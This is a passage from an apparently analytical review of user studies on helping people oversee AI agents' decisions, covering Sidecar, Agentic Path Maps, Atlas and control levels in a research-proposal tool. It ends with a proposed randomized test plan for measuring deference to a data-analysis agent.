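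The trial compared using all of Sidecar with working without it, so it cannot separate the effect of the decision cards from that of the chat. Pu and colleagues did not assess whether people ended up with videos or tools closer to what they wanted. Sidecar is another AI system that selects what the user thinks about. Testers could check whether it steers people by randomly varying the decisions it shows and seeing whether the finished work changes accordingly.

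### Showing the paths an agent did not take

After an agent finishes a task, an Agentic Path Map shows the user several defensible ways of doing it and the result of each. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea with 48 novice analysts and two questions on which defensible analyses give different answers. The questions were whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight.

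Each person worked on both questions, with a single analysis for one and several for the other:

1. They placed a line on a scale to show the most likely answer, and set the range of other answers they found plausible.
2. They examined the analysis or analyses, which the experimenters described as AI-generated, for as long as they liked, with encouragement to move on after ten minutes.
3. They gave their answer and range again, without being able to see the results.
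4. They rated their mental effort and said what they would do next.

People who saw a single analysis always got the one with the lowest or highest result of the nine available. People who saw several got either all nine or the three with the lowest, middle and highest results. The experimenters used weight of advice to measure how far people moved towards an extreme result.

On the questionnaire, people rated three kinds of mental effort from 1 to 9. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented, and germane load is the productive effort of learning.

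| Measure | Change with several paths | Effect size (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) |
| Distance of final answer from the median result | −0.95 standardised units | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) |
| Width of the plausible range | +0.02 of the scale | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) |
| Intrinsic load | +0.67 points | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) |
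| Extraneous load | +0.41 points | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) |
| Germane load | +0.18 points | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) |

The change in weight of advice is substantial. Someone who would have moved 60% of the way to an extreme result shown alone would move about 32% of the way if they also saw other results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the effect size of 0.63 very large, but their thresholds put anything above 0.4 in that category. It is medium by the usual convention for differences in standard deviations. They also dropped scores below −0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned when they registered the study.

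An ordinary agent would probably mislead people less than the single analysis in this experiment, whose result was always the most extreme one available.

People who saw several analyses barely widened the range of answers they found plausible, even though some of the analyses pointed in opposite directions. Seeing alternatives changed their best guess more than it increased their doubt. Some said they had settled on the median, and four tried to find the one correct analysis. One of those four also chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed, which is a risk whenever people are shown several results.

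Seeing nine paths instead of three reduced the weight of advice a little further (an effect of −0.20), increased intrinsic load (0.22) and slightly reduced germane load (−0.14). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise, but the evidence for this is weak because they had not preregistered the comparison and all the intervals include zero. The interval for weight of advice runs from −0.74 to 0.34, so nine paths could be much better than three or somewhat worse. A sample like this one would not save computing either, since an agent has to run all nine analyses to find the lowest, middle and highest results.

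The strongest argument for showing alternatives may be that people rarely thought of any themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 novices named a specific different variable or statistical model. Another ten said in general terms that they would change one. Experts would probably name more, but an agent that shows alternatives only when its user questions a choice will often not show any.

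### Reading a long run afterwards

After an agent runs for hours, the user may have more than a hundred documents to review. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a workspace that draws the run as a tree, with the research goal at its root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and why. The user can also arrange the papers, hypotheses and findings in six layouts, including a table and a timeline.

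Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions. On average, an agent worked on each question for 84 minutes and produced 170 items. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer, spending 20 minutes on each. The chat also recorded the directions the agent had not pursued, but the researchers had to find them in a long transcript.

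Researchers' median rating of how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Their median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Every researcher felt more confident about identifying next steps with Atlas, and eight treated the abandoned directions as a list of things they could try.

Sidecar made people work harder, probably because without it they could do something else while they waited. People felt less burdened with Atlas, probably because they had to review the run either way and Atlas gave them a more convenient record of it. Whether a design adds to users' workload therefore depends partly on whether they would have checked the agent's decisions anyway.

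The trial measured what the participating researchers felt they understood. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether participants verified the work more accurately or did better research. Six of them later used Atlas for about a week, and one participant's experience hints that it can correct mistakes. This researcher had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

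People who can see their options may still follow the agent's recommendation. Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers about the agents they already used. One said they followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out possible decisions with its reasons. Suh and colleagues present this as evidence that people delegate more when they can see an agent's decisions. The figure is one person's estimate, and the recommendations may have been good. Still, it is close to the 86% of choices on which analysts followed a randomly assigned lean, so showing users a list of options may do little to keep them deciding for themselves if the agent also ranks the options.

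Users who see several options may still ask the agent to rank them. In the Path Maps experiment, two of the people who saw several analyses wanted to know which one the agent preferred. A tester could give all participants the same options and, for half of the participants, mark a randomly chosen option as recommended. Comparing the two groups would show how much the recommendation reduces the benefit of seeing alternatives.

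### More control did not steadily feel better

If people want to keep some decisions, giving them more controls seems an obvious remedy. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, tested this with 54 researchers who used AI agents to develop a research proposal. Each researcher used one of three versions:

- **Low control:** the researcher supplied keywords and customised the initial ideas, then the agents chose the literature, wrote the proposal and evaluated it.
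- **Medium control:** the researcher could also choose which literature to focus on and adjust sections by prompting, but had little ability to edit the text or guide revisions in detail.
- **Intensive control:** the researcher could direct and edit every stage, including the agents' evaluation of the proposal.

People did not feel steadily better supported in their creativity as control increased. The low-control and intensive-control versions helped in different ways and required different kinds of effort. In interviews, researchers said they had put less effort into coming up with ideas and more into verifying them and making sense of the system. But the low-effort ideas varied in quality, and the researchers engaged less deeply with the proposal.

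The level of control also did not determine whose work researchers considered the proposal to be. At every level, those who called it human work credited the human with the main contribution, and those who called it AI work credited the AI. The division of credit varied between levels only among those who called it co-created. Researchers also considered where the original idea came from and who had developed it.

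The versions differed in many features at once, so Liu and colleagues cannot say which controls helped. Partial control may be frustrating, since a researcher with the medium version could see that a sentence was wrong but had little power to fix it. With 54 people divided among three versions, chance could also produce an uneven pattern. The study is still a reason not to assume that adding controls will make people feel more supported.

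### A test plan for a new design

The trials of Path Maps, Sidecar and Atlas had 48, 16 and 14 participants, many of them students, researchers or technology workers. Each person's main test was a single session. The results are useful for choosing designs to test, but they cannot show whether people still look at the alternatives after the novelty wears off.

Suppose a company has a data-analysis agent that delivers a finished report. The company wants to know whether the agent should also show the three choices that most affected the result, with the result under each alternative. It could randomly assign analysts to one of four versions, all using the same model:

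- **Report only:** the agent makes every choice and delivers the report.
- **Alternatives afterwards:** the agent delivers the report with the three choices and their alternatives.
- **Questions first:** the agent asks about the main choices it can foresee before it begins.
- **Longer explanation:** the agent delivers the report with an explanation of the three choices that takes as long to read as the alternatives do, but does not mention them.

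The test includes a longer explanation because people who saw several paths also spent over two minutes more on the results. If the longer explanation helped as much as the alternatives did, the extra attention would explain the benefit.

Before each task, the analysts would privately write down what they wanted from the analysis and any facts that might affect it. The company would then measure several outcomes.

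| Outcome | Measurement | Result that favours the design |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Randomly set which defensible option the agent favours | The agent's preference changes fewer choices |
| Fit | Independent reviewers compare the final report with the analyst's private notes | Fewer choices conflict with what the analyst wanted |
| Judgement | Include some choices that are clearly wrong and others that are clearly right | Analysts reject more wrong choices and no more right ones |
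| Awareness | Ask analysts to name the main choices and an alternative to each | Analysts name more of them correctly |
| Cost | Record mental demand and all time spent, including review and later corrections | Time saved on corrections exceeds time spent reviewing |
| Lasting effect | Give everyone the report-only version in the final session | Analysts still ask about alternatives |

A test should not measure deference alone, because analysts who chose at random would show none but would still do badly on fit and judgement.

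The number of analysts needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If analysts follow the agent's preference 86% of the time with the report-only version and 70% with the alternatives, the preference's effect falls from 72 percentage points to 40. The company needs about 100 analysts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if each analyst makes one choice. It needs fewer if each makes several, but four choices by one analyst provide less information than four choices by four analysts.

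The trial should last at least eight weeks, with comparable tasks each week and full measurements in weeks one, four and eight. The company should also log how often analysts open the alternatives. If they open them for 80% of reports in the first week but 15% in the eighth, the design has lost most of its protective effect, even if the first week's results were excellent.

A test that measures only speed and satisfaction could easily favour the wrong version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts take 20 minutes per task with the report-only version and rate it 6.2 out of 7. With the version that has alternatives, they take 26 minutes and rate it 5.6, because comparing results is tiring. But 30% of the reports from the first version contain a choice that conflicts with what the analyst wanted, compared with 10% from the second. The ratings don't reflect this because most analysts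 have not yet noticed the conflict when they rate the version.

If each conflict takes two hours to fix, the report-only version takes an average of 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 56 minutes per report, and the version with alternatives takes 26 + 0.1 × 120 = 38. The extra six minutes of review save time overall whenever a conflict takes more than half an hour to fix. If a fix takes only ten minutes, the averages are 23 and 27 minutes, and the company would do better letting the agent choose and fixing conflicts afterward.
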